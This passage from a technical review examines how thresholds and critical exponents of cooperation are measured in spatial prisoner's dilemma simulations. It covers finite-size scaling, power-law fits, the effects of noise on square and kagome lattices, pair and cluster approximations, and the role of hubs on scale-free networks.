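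For $L = 200$, the largest lattice that Santos and colleagues used, $L^{1.76}$ is about 11,000 steps. The survival time also depends on a model-specific constant, but many populations at the threshold probably die out during the 100,000 discarded steps. The long-run share must therefore be measured at some distance from the threshold.

The lattice must also be much larger than the correlation length, the distance over which players' strategies are statistically related. Just below the upper threshold, the correlation length is roughly the size of the gaps between colonies of cooperators, and it grows as $\Delta^{-0.734}$. Measuring ten times closer to the threshold therefore requires a lattice about 5.4 times as wide, with 29 times as many players. Since the run must also last 20 times as long, the simulation needs nearly 600 times as many updates.

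Hauert and Szabó accordingly increased the side of the lattice from 400 to 1000 and the averaging time from 10,000 to a million steps as they approached the upper threshold. In the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) say that accurate work needs sides from 400 to 7200 and settling times from 1,000 to a million steps. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, suggests checking that the typical fluctuation in a strategy's share is much smaller than the share itself.

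Santos and colleagues used lattices with sides of 100 and 200, which are small by these standards. Averaging over 200 runs reduces random error, but it can't correct a bias that the small lattice size causes in every run.

Another remedy is to average only over runs in which both strategies are still present, as Santos and colleagues did when they followed the shares over time. De Oliveira and Dickman (2005), in *How to simulate the quasi-stationary state*, explain that such averages describe the "quasi-stationary" state, the steady behaviour of populations that have not yet reached an absorbing state. These averages still change early on and fluctuate strongly later, when few runs remain, so the researcher has to choose a window in between.

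De Oliveira and Dickman avoid this choice by keeping a list of configurations from earlier in the run. Whenever the population is about to enter the absorbing state, their program replaces it with a random configuration from the list. They tested the method on the contact process, where it gave the same results as conventional simulation and, at the threshold, took about a tenth of the computing time.

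### Fitting a power law

Near the thresholds, the long-run shares of cooperators, $\rho_C$, and defectors, $\rho_D$, should follow

$$\rho_C \propto (b_{c2}-b)^{\beta}, \qquad \rho_D \propto (b-b_{c1})^{\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms turns each power law into a straight line with slope $\beta$. Santos and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of the distance from a trial threshold, chose the threshold that gave the best straight line, and read the exponent from its slope. Because both values come from the same fit, an error in one affects the other.

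A calculation shows how large the effect is. Take an upper threshold of 1.6644, Szabó and Tőke's value for $K = 0.5$ with self-interaction, and an exponent of 0.58. Between $b = 1.60$ and $b = 1.66$, the distance from the threshold shrinks from 0.0644 to 0.0044, so the share of cooperators falls by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.0644}{0.0044}\right)^{0.58} \approx 4.7.$$

Now suppose a researcher has exact values of this share at $b = 1.60$, 1.64 and 1.66 but assumes the wrong threshold. The slopes on the logarithmic plot would be:

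| Assumed threshold | Slope from 1.60 to 1.64 | Slope from 1.64 to 1.66 | Slope from 1.60 to 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6620 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1.6640 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1.6644 (correct) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1.6650 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1.6700 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1.6750 | 0.74 | 1.17 | 0.97 |

An error in the threshold shifts the exponent in the same direction. An error of about 0.01 makes the decline look linear, with an exponent near 1, which would put the transition in a different class. The error can also be detected by comparing the slopes in the two intervals, which are equal only when the threshold is correct. However, an error of 0.0004 makes the slopes differ by only about 0.02, which random error in a real simulation could easily hide. Szabó and Tőke gave an uncertainty of 0.0002 for this threshold and 0.03 for the exponent.

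The same effect probably explains the least accurate exponent that Santos and colleagues found at $K = 1$. At the upper threshold with self-interaction, they report $\beta = 0.557 \pm 0.006$, which is below the directed percolation value of 0.584 by more than four times the stated error. They give the threshold as $1.6305 \pm 0.0005$ and fit the exponent at distances of roughly 0.0025 to 0.025 from it. If the true threshold is 0.0003 higher, an exponent of 0.584 would appear as about 0.557 over this range. The stated error in the exponent seems to leave out the uncertainty in the threshold, so the result is compatible with directed percolation.

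A power-law fit also needs measurements close enough to the threshold for the law to hold but far enough away to avoid chance extinctions, and such a range does not always exist. Santos and colleagues found that the fit worked only up to $K = 2$ without self-interaction and up to $K = 10$ with it. At higher noise, the smallest shares they could measure were too large to show the approach to zero. Without self-interaction, the coexistence region at $K = 10$ is only 0.0038 wide, which leaves little room for a fit at either end.

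The lower threshold, where defectors die out, can be harder to fit than the upper one. Hauert found this in the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool that is multiplied by a factor $r$ and shared among them. On a lattice with eight neighbours, cooperators die out below about $r = 3$ and defectors above about $r = 3.65$. The decline of cooperators fits a power law, while the decline of defectors looks linear. Hauert suspects that the decline of defectors also follows a power law, but one that becomes visible only very close to the threshold, where populations take very long to settle.

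### Following the share over time

The settling time becomes useful if the researcher studies the decline itself instead of waiting for it to end. At the threshold, the share of the losing strategy falls as a power of time,

$$\rho(t) \propto t^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha \approx 0.45$ in two-dimensional directed percolation. Each tenfold increase in time then reduces the share to about 35 per cent of its previous value. On a plot of the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of time, this decline is a straight line. In the coexistence region, the share eventually levels off, so the curve bends upwards. If the strategy is dying out, the curve bends downwards.

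Santos and colleagues applied this test at $K = 1$ without self-interaction. Near the upper threshold, they compared $b = 1.0345$, 1.0350, 1.0354, 1.0360 and 1.0365, and the curve for 1.0354 was straight, with a slope of 0.455. Near the lower threshold, they tracked the share of defectors at values of $b$ spaced 0.0005 apart, and the curve for 0.9765 was straight, with a slope of 0.443.

The test also worked at high noise, where the fit to long-run shares had failed. The decline was much slower there, so the runs had to last about 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, and the number of runs was doubled to 400.

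Most of their values of $\alpha$ are slightly below 0.451, possibly because the assumed thresholds lie just inside the coexistence region, where the curves have begun to level off. With self-interaction at $K = 1$, a slightly higher upper threshold would explain the low values of both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging only over surviving runs could also make the curves level off at late times, because it leaves out the populations in which the share has reached zero.

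Curves from different temptations provide a further check. Before the population has had time to settle, it behaves almost as it would at the threshold. The share should therefore depend on time and distance through

$$\rho(t) = t^{-\alpha} F\!\left(t\,\Delta^{\beta/\alpha}\right),$$

where $F$ is a function with one branch for each side of the threshold. If a researcher plots $\rho\,t^{\alpha}$ against $t\,\Delta^{\beta/\alpha}$ with the right threshold and exponents, the curves for all temptations fall onto these two branches. This is called a data collapse.

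Santos and colleagues obtained such a collapse at both thresholds. At $K = 1$, they used exponents they had already measured, so the collapse tests those exponents. For the largest noise levels in the table above, they had no measured $\beta$ and chose the value that gave the best collapse, so those values are weaker evidence for directed percolation than the ones at $K = 1$.

### Comparing lattice sizes

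Finite-size scaling uses the errors of small lattices to study the transition. At the threshold, a population follows the power law in time until related groups of players span the whole lattice, which takes a time proportional to $L^z$, with $z \approx 1.76$. Plots of $\rho\,t^{\alpha}$ against $t/L^z$ should therefore fall on one curve for all lattice sizes. If the assumed threshold is wrong, the curves separate, because populations on larger lattices last long enough to level off or die out for reasons unrelated to lattice size.

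Saif and Gade ran this test on the Nowak-May game with spontaneous defection, at a temptation of 1.05. Using lattices with sides of up to 512 and discarding a million steps near the transition, they estimated the critical probability of spontaneous defection to be $0.2708 \pm 0.0005$ per step. The curves for different lattice sizes collapsed with $z = 1.76 \pm 0.03$. They also measured $\beta = 0.57$ and a decay exponent of 0.456. The agreement of three independent exponents is stronger evidence for directed percolation than $\beta$ alone, the only exponent most earlier studies of the game had measured.

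Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, used much larger lattices, with sides of up to 4096. In their game on a triangular lattice, the temptation is fixed at 1.1 and the sucker's payoff $S$ varies. Cooperators die out below $S = 0.03754 \pm 0.00001$. This threshold is in the Snowdrift game, not the prisoner's dilemma, so it can't be compared directly with $b_{c2}$. Smaller lattices departed from the power law sooner, at about $t = L^z$ for a lattice of side $L$, which is about 17,000 steps for a side of 256 and over two million for a side of 4096.

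Villegas and Meloni also used a method that avoids finite-size effects. They placed a single cooperator among defectors and stopped each run before its descendants could reach the edge of the lattice. At the threshold, the chance that any descendants survive to time $t$ should fall as $t^{-0.45}$, while their average number, counting the runs in which they died out, should grow as $t^{0.23}$. The measured exponents were 0.44 and 0.22. This game required 460 million runs because the descendants die out early in most of them.

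Researchers can also locate a threshold without a power-law fit by comparing lattices of different sizes. De Oliveira and Dickman calculated the ratio of the average squared share to the square of the average share, $\langle\rho^2\rangle/\langle\rho\rangle^2$, for surviving populations of the contact process. When this ratio is plotted against the infection rate, the curves for different lattice sizes cross near the threshold, and the crossings get closer to it as the lattices grow.

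### Reading a threshold off a coarse grid

A simpler approach is to plot the share of cooperators at widely spaced temptations and note where it reaches zero. If the threshold is 1.6644, as calculated above, and the temptations are 0.05 apart, cooperators would be present at $b = 1.65$ and absent at $b = 1.70$. From the plot alone, the threshold could lie anywhere between these values, an interval a hundred times as wide as the steps Santos and colleagues used in their test over time.

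The curve's shape makes guessing the threshold within this interval unreliable. At $b = 1.65$, the share of cooperators would still be 42 per cent of its value at $b = 1.60$. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at about 1.686, which is 0.02 too high. The drop to zero at the next grid point could also make the continuous transition look discontinuous.

A coarse grid of $b$ values can miss a threshold. Without self-interaction at $K = 1$, the coexistence region runs from $b = 0.9765$ to $b = 1.0354$. A grid that starts at $b = 1$ and rises in steps of 0.05 has one point in this region and none below it, so simulations on that grid would show coexistence at $b = 1$ and full defection at every other point.

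*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) reads a threshold off a curve for a game in which cooperation also affects the players' environment. On a square lattice of 100 by 100 players, cooperation drops sharply at a temptation of about 3 and then settles near 18 per cent. Cooperators survive on both sides of the drop, so it does not mark their extinction. A curve from one lattice size also cannot show whether the drop is a true jump or a steep continuous change.

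Under unconditional imitation, a coarse grid such as Segovia-Martin's is much less of a problem. The results can change only at certain ratios, which can be calculated in advance, so one simulation between each pair of neighbouring ratios is enough to find where the results actually change.

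## Noise and the pattern of connections: lattices and random regular graphs with equal degree

The noise $K$ in the Fermi rule shifts both thresholds, and the direction of the shift depends on how the players are connected. In 2005, Szabó and colleagues compared three networks on which every player has four neighbours, so the number of games each player plays could not explain differences between the networks. They used the weak game without self-interaction and measured the upper threshold $b_{c2}$ at many noise levels.

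The square lattice is the simplest of the three and contains no triangles. The kagome lattice is a pattern of triangles and hexagons in which neighbouring triangles meet at a corner, so every player belongs to two triangles. In the clique lattice, players form groups of four, and each player is linked to the other three members of its group and to one player in an adjacent group. The chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other is zero on the square lattice, $1/3$ on the kagome lattice and $1/2$ on the clique lattice.

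### The best level of noise

On the square lattice, $b_{c2}$ peaks near a noise level of $K = 0.32$ and falls towards 1 as $K$ goes to zero or infinity. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, report a peak value of 1.078. The clique lattice has nearly the same curve. On the kagome lattice, the threshold is $3/2$ at zero noise and falls steadily as noise increases.

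Because of the peak, raising the noise at a fixed temptation on the square lattice can first let cooperators survive and then eliminate them. At $b = 1.03$, Szabó and Fáth find only defectors below $K = 0.0841$, coexistence up to $K = 1.151$, and only defectors above that. Both transitions are continuous and fit directed percolation.

A small block of cooperators shows why cooperation fails at low noise. Below are the scores on the square lattice around a two-by-two block, in bold, just after a defector above it has started to cooperate:

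$$
\begin{array}{cccc}
b & \mathbf{1} & 2b & 0\\
b & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{2} & b\\
b & \mathbf{2} & \mathbf{2} & b
\end{array}
$$

Before the newcomer joined, each cooperator in the block earned 2 and each defector beside it earned $b$, so the block was safe at any temptation below 2. The newcomer gives the defector on its right a second cooperating neighbour, so that defector now earns $2b$, while the cooperator below it still earns 2. If $b$ is above 1, the cooperator tends to copy the defector, and the block loses a corner. If $b$ is below 1, the defector tends to join the block. At very low noise, defectors can therefore invade a growing block at any temptation above 1, and the measured threshold ends up at 1.

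At $b = 1.03$ the defector's advantage over that cooperator is only 0.06, while the original block's advantage over the defectors around it is 0.97. Moderate noise blurs the small difference and leaves the large one almost intact:

| $K$ | Cooperator earning 2 copies defector earning 2.06 | Defector earning 1.03 copies cooperator earning 2 | Cooperators at $b = 1.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 | die out |
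| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.96 | survive |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.62 | die out |

The probabilities apply once a player has picked that neighbour. They explain why the best noise level lies between the two payoff differences, but they do not determine the threshold, because larger colonies pass through many other shapes.

Szolnoki and colleagues also gave each player its own noise level $K$ and let players copy a neighbour's noise level as well as its strategy, using the Fermi rule for both. On the square lattice at $b = 1.05$, one of five initial noise levels took over the population after about 1,000 steps. Across the prisoner's dilemma part of the coexistence region, the level that took over was slightly below the one at which cooperators are most common.

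On the kagome lattice, they found that the threshold falls steadily as noise increases, so cooperators survive the highest temptations when noise is low. But at a fixed temptation below $b \approx 1.18$, the share of cooperators has two peaks as noise varies, one near zero noise and a higher one at moderate noise.

### Triangles that span the network

On the kagome lattice, unlike the square lattice, the defector that exploits a new cooperator also neighbours the established cooperator whose payoff the newcomer has raised. Suppose three players in a triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each of the three earns 2, and the defectors next to them earn $b$. Every corner of this triangle also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two players defect. When one of those two starts to cooperate, the cooperator at the shared corner gains a third cooperating neighbour and earns 3. The remaining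 defector in the second triangle now earns $2b$. If $2b < 3$, or $b < 3/2$, it earns less than the cooperator at the shared corner and tends to start cooperating too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, give this explanation for the threshold of $3/2$ and add that growth stops at a defector between two branches of cooperators, because it can exploit both. On the kagome lattice, a tree of triangles can run into its own branches. To avoid this, they built a random graph from triangles that share corners, in which each player still has four neighbours but large loops are rare. At low noise, cooperators did better on this graph than on any other network in the comparison. Defectors survive there too, because growing trees can still block one another.

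| Network with four neighbours | Do overlapping triangles span it? | $b_{c2}$ as $K \to 0$ | Noise at which $b_{c2}$ peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | No triangles | 1 | about 0.32 |
| Clique lattice | No, only within groups | 1 | about the same |
| Random regular graph | Almost no triangles | 1 | about 0.37 |
| Kagome lattice | Yes | $3/2$ | 0 |
| Random graph of triangles | Yes | $3/2$ | 0 |
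| Chain with second neighbours | Yes, along a line | 1 | above 0 |

Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive in the zero-noise limit only if overlapping triangles span the network, so that a path can cross it from one triangle to the next through shared players. The clique lattice has more triangles than the kagome lattice but fails this condition, because single links connect its groups. When a player in a group of defectors copies a cooperator across one of these links, it earns 1 from that cooperator. The other three members of its group each earn $b$ from the new cooperator and have no link to the original one, so the new cooperator soon returns to defection.

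Further simulations mostly supported the conjecture. Cooperators survived at low noise on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, where triangles span the network. They died out on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles.

However, one supporting case, the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours per player, does not fit. Szabó and colleagues list it among the networks spanned by triangles, but the nearest-neighbour version of this lattice has no triangles, because every link joins the corner of a cube to the centre of one. If cooperators do survive there at zero noise, spanning triangles are not necessary in general. The comparison among four-neighbour networks does not depend on this case.

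The contrast between the square and kagome lattices also appears in a public goods game. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, simulated a version in which each player's score comes from one group of $G$ players, made up of the player and its neighbours, and each cooperator contributes 1. With $K = 0.001$ and the pool's multiplier $r$ between $G/2$ and $G$, cooperators died out on the square lattice but coexisted with defectors on the kagome, triangular and eight-neighbour lattices. Clusters could expand and be invaded on all of these lattices, but invasions were more frequent on the square lattice.

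Triangles do not favour cooperation in every game. In the usual public goods game, players also collect payoffs from the groups centred on their neighbours. Each player's score therefore depends on players two links away, and the network of direct links no longer describes who affects whom. When half the players cooperated at the start, Flores and colleagues found more cooperators on the square lattice than on the kagome lattice. Cooperation survived only on the kagome lattice when just 10 per cent cooperated at the start. In this game, clusters of cooperators on the square lattice need to be larger before they can grow.

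### Why papers usually quote only the upper threshold

The lower threshold $b_{c1}$ also depends on noise, but on these two-dimensional lattices it stays at or below 1. Szolnoki and colleagues found a minimum of 0.940 on the square lattice. On both the square and kagome lattices, $b_{c1}$ approaches 1 as the noise goes to zero or grows without limit. On the square lattice, a moderate amount of noise therefore widens the coexistence region in both directions, so that some cooperators survive above $b = 1$ and some defectors survive below it.

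Full cooperation thus requires $b < 1$, where the game is a Stag Hunt and a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too. For this reason, Szabó and Fáth leave the lower transition out of the rest of their analysis. Papers restricted to the prisoner's dilemma can report only the upper transition, and their phase diagrams often start at $b = 1$, already inside the coexistence region.

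Results for a slightly different game show how far inside the coexistence region $b = 1$ lies. Hauert and Szabó used a temptation of $1+r$ and a sucker's payoff of $-r$, which becomes the weak game at $b = 1$ when $r$ goes to zero. In that limit, with $K = 0.1$, the average payoff per game was 0.635 on the square lattice and 0.654 on a random regular graph. These averages equal the fractions of players who cooperate, because two cooperators earn 1 each and a cooperator and a defector earn 1 between them. More than a third of the players therefore defect when there is almost nothing to gain from it, and the lower threshold must lie below 1 on the random graph as well.

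Sakamoto and Ueda (2023), in *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, mapped the same game on a square lattice, including negative values of $r$. The border of full cooperation lay at negative $r$, outside the prisoner's dilemma, and shifted back and forth with noise much as in the weak game. Their map also shows coexistence at high noise, well beyond the main region, but this is probably an artefact of short simulations. At high noise payoffs hardly matter, and random copying takes a few thousand steps to bring 1,024 players to the same strategy. Sakamoto and Ueda ran their simulations for only 1,000 steps.

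The limit of 1 at very low noise is consistent with the lower threshold of $3/4$ that Santos and colleagues gave for exactly zero noise. Their threshold is the temptation below which the last defector can vanish, while 1 is probably the temptation above which defectors become a noticeable part of a large population.

### A chain that jumps from full cooperation to full defection

One network in the comparison, a large ring, does have full cooperation above $b = 1$ without self-interaction. Each player plays with the two nearest players on each side, so any three consecutive players form a triangle. These overlapping triangles span the network, but only along one dimension.

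Szabó and colleagues first described a direct jump from all-cooperate to all-defect as the temptation $b$ rises. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007), in *Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, simulated up to a million players and found this jump only when the noise $K$ exceeds about 0.15. The two thresholds then coincide at a $b$ slightly above 1, leaving no coexistence region. At lower noise the jump splits into two continuous transitions with a narrow coexistence region between them. All three phases meet at $K \approx 0.15$ and $b \approx 1.05$.

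The scores at a border between cooperators, in bold, and defectors show how cooperators can win above $b = 1$:

$$
\begin{array}{ccccccc}
\mathbf{4} & \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{2} & 2b & b & 0
\end{array}
$$

Three links cross this border. The cooperator earning 2 faces both the defector earning $2b$ and the one earning $b$, and the cooperator earning 3 faces the defector earning $2b$. Between $b = 1$ and $3/2$, the cooperator earns more in two of these three pairs. Once players start to switch, a defector can end up with three or four cooperating neighbours. This probably explains why cooperators lose their advantage at about $b = 1.05$ instead of $3/2$.

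On the chain, the two strategies cannot coexist when the border between them moves steadily in one direction, because each stretch of the losing strategy shrinks from both ends and cannot spread past the border. A shrinking cluster on a two-dimensional lattice can send out branches past the players replacing it. The winning strategy on the chain changes when the border's average motion reverses direction, so the outcome jumps between full cooperation and full defection.

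At $b = 1.03$, the chain passes through three transitions as the noise $K$ rises. Defectors take over at very low noise, both strategies coexist above $K \approx 0.079$, then cooperators take over, and at higher noise defectors take over again. At $K \approx 0.079$, the share of cooperators decays as a power of time with exponent 0.159, the value for one-dimensional directed percolation. When time increases tenfold, the share therefore falls to about 69 per cent of its earlier value, compared with about 35 per cent in two dimensions.

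Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki then added random links to the chain, allowing each player at most five neighbours. Increasing the number of links by 2 per cent removed the direct jump, so that coexistence separated full cooperation from full defection at every noise level they studied. The coexistence region widened as they added more links. Once the increase exceeded roughly 4 per cent, the upper threshold also stayed above 1 in the zero-noise limit. This percentage is uncertain by about two percentage points because simulations at very low noise take so long to settle. The added links thus remove the one-dimensional restriction and let the triangles support cooperation as they do on the kagome lattice.

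Szabó and Fáth report simulations by Santos and Pacheco that show a contrasting effect of longer-range neighbours. Players on a chain had $z$ neighbours and used proportional imitation. Cooperators could survive for $z$ between 4 and about 64, but the range of temptations over which they survived narrowed as $z$ increased. With many neighbours, a chain behaves like a well-mixed population.

### Calculating the threshold from pairs and larger clusters

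A calculation that includes only the overall share of cooperators puts the threshold at 1 for every network and noise level. Pair approximation adds one piece of information, namely how often neighbouring players use each combination of strategies. Let $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DD}$ be the probabilities that a randomly chosen ordered pair of neighbours consists of two cooperators, a cooperator followed by a defector, or two defectors. To find out how these frequencies change, the calculation also needs the probabilities of larger groups, because a player's score depends on all its neighbours. Hauert and Szabó build these from pairs:

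$$
p_{s,s',s''} \approx \frac{p_{s,s'}\,p_{s',s''}}{p_{s'}},
$$

where $s$, $s'$ and $s''$ are the strategies of three players in a row and $p_{s'}$ is the overall share of the middle one's strategy. The formula assumes that once the middle player's strategy is known, the strategies of the other two are independent.

For a pair of neighbours who may copy each other, the full calculation covers every combination of strategies among their six other neighbours, weighting each by its estimated probability and by the copying probability from the Fermi rule. This gives two differential equations, for $p_{CC}$ and $p_{CD}$. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run share of cooperators.

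The method correctly predicts that cooperators can survive above $b = 1$, but it greatly overestimates how far. In Hauert and Szabó's game with $K = 0.1$, it predicts that cooperators die out at $r = 0.290$, whereas in simulations on the square lattice they die out at $r = 0.0211$. In the weak game, its upper threshold goes to 2 as the noise goes to zero, while the simulated threshold goes to 1.

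The value of 2 follows from the independence assumption. Near the threshold almost everyone defects, so the calculation assumes that a defector next to a cooperator has three defecting neighbours and earns $b$. A cooperator with at least two cooperating neighbours beats this defector whenever $b < 2$. In the pair equations at zero noise, rare cooperators cluster so that about 60 per cent of each one's neighbours cooperate. They then win about 65 per cent of the comparisons at the edges of their colonies and spread at any temptation between 1 and 2. In the simulations, however, one defector often touches two or three members of the same colony and earns $2b$ or $3b$, as in the block of four above.

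Larger clusters include some of these arrangements. The calculation then tracks the frequencies of all strategy patterns on a block of several players, instead of on pairs, and joins overlapping blocks by the same kind of formula. Szabó and colleagues obtained the correct limit of 1 on the square lattice with blocks of two by two and three by three players. At $K = 0.4$, the nine-player version gives an upper threshold of 1.0661, close to the simulated 1.0728. The four-player version wrongly predicts a sudden jump to full defection. The nine-player version predicts a continuous decline, but a linear one instead of the power law of directed percolation. According to Szabó and Fáth, no finite block can reproduce that power law.

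The block size needed depends on the network. On the kagome lattice, the three players of one triangle are enough to give the correct upper threshold of $3/2$ at zero noise. But for the lower threshold, Szolnoki and colleagues found that the three-player calculation approaches $3/4$ instead of 1, and that five players are needed to get the correct value. On the clique lattice, a group of four overestimates cooperation, while two linked groups match the simulations well when $K < 0.3$.

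Vukov and colleagues found that pair approximation gave the wrong limit at zero noise on a random regular graph, even though the graph has almost none of the short loops that can make the method inaccurate. Clusters of five and eight players also gave the wrong limit, and the calculated threshold fell to 1 only with clusters of 11. Two neighbours of a defector can belong to the same colony even if the defector is their only connection, for instance after a player in the middle of the colony has switched to defection. The correlations that the smaller clusters miss therefore come from the colony's history as well as from loops in the network.

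### Random regular graphs and the linear decline

Pair approximation gives the same result for a square lattice and a random network of the same degree, because it leaves out whether a player's neighbours connect to one another through other players. In simulations, the two networks differ clearly. Hauert and Szabó started from a square lattice and replaced links with random ones while keeping four neighbours per player. Replacing all the links produces a random regular graph, and replacing a few produces what they call a regular small-world network. At $K = 0.1$, cooperators survived to a higher temptation on the random graph than on the lattice, and a network with 3 per cent of its links replaced lay between the two. The square lattice has no triangles, so randomising its links mainly removes longer loops.

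Vukov and colleagues measured the upper threshold on random regular graphs of up to four million players. The curve resembles that of the square lattice, with a peak at $K \approx 0.37$ and a limit of 1 at both ends, but it lies higher. Above $K \approx 0.4$, the random regular graph has a higher threshold than the square lattice, the kagome lattice and the random graph of triangles. Vukov and colleagues attribute the random regular graph's advantage over the square lattice to its lack of loops. A colony of cooperators on a lattice grows branches that come close to each other, and a defector caught between two branches earns a high score. On a tree-like network, branches of the same colony seldom meet again.

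Loops also affect how cooperators disappear. On the square lattice, their share near the threshold is proportional to $(b_{c2}-b)^{0.58}$. Hauert and Szabó found a straight-line decline on both the random regular and the small-world networks, and Vukov and colleagues found the same on random regular graphs. The exponent is then 1. Such a transition is of mean-field type, because an equation for the average share alone is enough to describe it. When the share $\rho$ of cooperators is small,

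$$
\frac{d\rho}{dt} \approx g\rho - h\rho^2,
$$

where $g$ is the rate at which isolated colonies multiply and $h$ measures how much they get in each other's way. The long-run share is $g/h$. Since $g$ shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so does the share. At the threshold itself $g = 0$, and the share eventually falls as $1/t$.

This equation fails on a two-dimensional lattice because colonies that descend from the same ancestor stay close together. They collide far more often than the average share suggests, while large areas contain no cooperators. On a random graph, related colonies scatter quickly. A player can reach 220 others within ten links on the square lattice, but about 118,000 on a tree-like network of the same degree. Distant colonies therefore mix almost as they would in a well-mixed population. Even the small-world network, with 3 per cent of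 its links replaced, has plenty of shortcuts, since a patch of eight or nine players contains, on average, one end of a random link.

Directed percolation has the exponent 1 in four or more dimensions, so it can also produce the linear decline. Villegas and Meloni derived an equation for the Fermi rule that has the same form as the standard equation for directed percolation. It contains the two terms above, plus random fluctuations and movement between neighbouring areas. Their simulations on a triangular lattice gave the two-dimensional exponents, while the same kind of game in a well-mixed population gave mean-field exponents. At the threshold of a well-mixed population of $N$ players, the share in surviving populations falls as $N^{-1/2}$ and their lifetime grows as $N^{1/2}$.

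These tests support the explanation but do not measure the exponents on a random regular graph with fixed links, where the evidence is the straight-line decline in the simulations. In the simplest version of the theory, where the equation above holds with only ordinary random fluctuations, the variance of the cooperator share, multiplied by $N$, stays finite at the threshold. But Vukov and colleagues found that at low noise the variance grew roughly as $1/\rho^2$ as cooperators became rare. Their low-noise results also depended on the size of the network, possibly because a finite random graph still contains a few short loops.

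## Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks: unequal numbers of neighbours

A cooperator with four neighbours can earn at most 4, while one with a hundred neighbours can earn 100. Francisco Santos (not the Santos of the 2017 square-lattice study) and Jorge Pacheco showed how much this matters in *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2005). They put the weak prisoner's dilemma on Barabási-Albert networks, where a few hubs have far more links than other players. Players added up the payoffs from all their games, then updated their strategies simultaneously by proportional imitation, with the payoff difference divided by $b$ times the larger of the two players' degrees.

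Cooperators dominated at every temptation Santos and Pacheco studied. On the square lattice, with random imitation and no self-interaction, cooperators die out before $b$ reaches 1.1. Szabó and Fáth report even more cooperation on a network in which each new node links to both ends of an existing link, which creates many triangles.

Other researchers soon questioned how general the effect is. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005) found that the results on Barabási-Albert networks depend strongly on the copying rule. The review *Evolutionary game theory* concludes that unequal degrees mainly help cooperators in Snowdrift games, and the weak prisoner's dilemma is only on the border with those games. According to *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* (2015), cooperation fails on Barabási-Albert networks in the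 full prisoner's dilemma. Link costs, random errors and weak selection can also reduce the advantage.

### How a hub gains or loses by being copied

The simplest network with a hub is a star, in which the other players, the leaves, are linked only to the hub. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008) analyse the star in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*. If the hub and $q$ of the leaves cooperate, the hub earns $q$ and each defecting leaf earns $b$, so the defecting leaves start copying the hub if $q > b$. Each leaf that switches raises the hub's score by 1, and eventually everyone cooperates. When the temptation $b$ is below 2, two cooperating leaves are enough.

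A defecting hub earns $b$ from each cooperating leaf, while those leaves earn nothing. They copy the hub one after another, its score falls to zero, and everyone defects.

A large star in which half the players cooperate at the start therefore ends in full cooperation about half the time and in full defection otherwise, even at temptations far above 2. The average over many runs is 50 per cent cooperation, although no population stays mixed. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) describes a similar tendency towards a single strategy as the usual finding for networks with very unequal degrees.

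Real scale-free networks have several hubs, and some are linked to each other. Suppose a cooperating hub is linked to a defecting hub, each has 50 other neighbours, and $b = 1.5$. The scores of the hubs are:

| | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each hub's other neighbours cooperate | 25 | 39 |
| All of them have copied their own hub | 50 | 1.5 |

The defecting hub starts with the higher score, but the cooperating hub is unlikely to copy it in time. A hub with 51 neighbours picks the other hub once in 51 steps on average, and at these scores the cooperating hub copies the defecting one with a probability of about 1 in 280 per step. A defecting neighbour with two links picks its hub every other step on average. If the hub is its only cooperating neighbour, the defecting neighbour copies it with a probability of 15 per cent per step. The neighbours therefore usually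 follow their own hubs before either hub changes. The defecting hub then has a probability of about 1 in 80 per step of copying the cooperating one.

The converted hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while the defectors around it each earn 1.5 from it. They therefore do not copy it, and it may return to defection. This happens with a probability of only about 1 in 160 per step, because the copying rule divides the defectors' advantage of 0.5 by $1.5 \times 51$. If the hub gains one more cooperating neighbour in the meantime, such as another hub or a player linked to both hubs, it earns 2 and its neighbours start to copy it.

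### Permanent and switching players

Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, followed individual players on Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert networks, because averages do not show which players cooperate or whether they always do. Each network had 4,000 players and a mean degree of 4, and half the players cooperated at the start. The players used proportional imitation and updated synchronously. After at least 5,000 generations, once the share of cooperators was steady, the researchers recorded every player's strategy for another 10,000 generations. They averaged the results over at least 1,000 combinations of network and starting pattern.

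They found three groups:

- Permanent cooperators cooperated in all 10,000 generations.
- Permanent defectors defected in all of them.
- Switching players did both.

If $\rho_c$ is the share of permanent cooperators, $\rho_f$ the share of switching players and $\tau$ the fraction of time that switching players spend cooperating, the average level of cooperation is

$$\langle c\rangle = \rho_c + \rho_f\,\tau.$$

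A population can have 40 per cent cooperation because about 40 per cent of its players always cooperate and few switch between cooperating and defecting, or because every player switches and cooperates 40 per cent of the time. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that switching players were the largest group over a wide range of temptation values.

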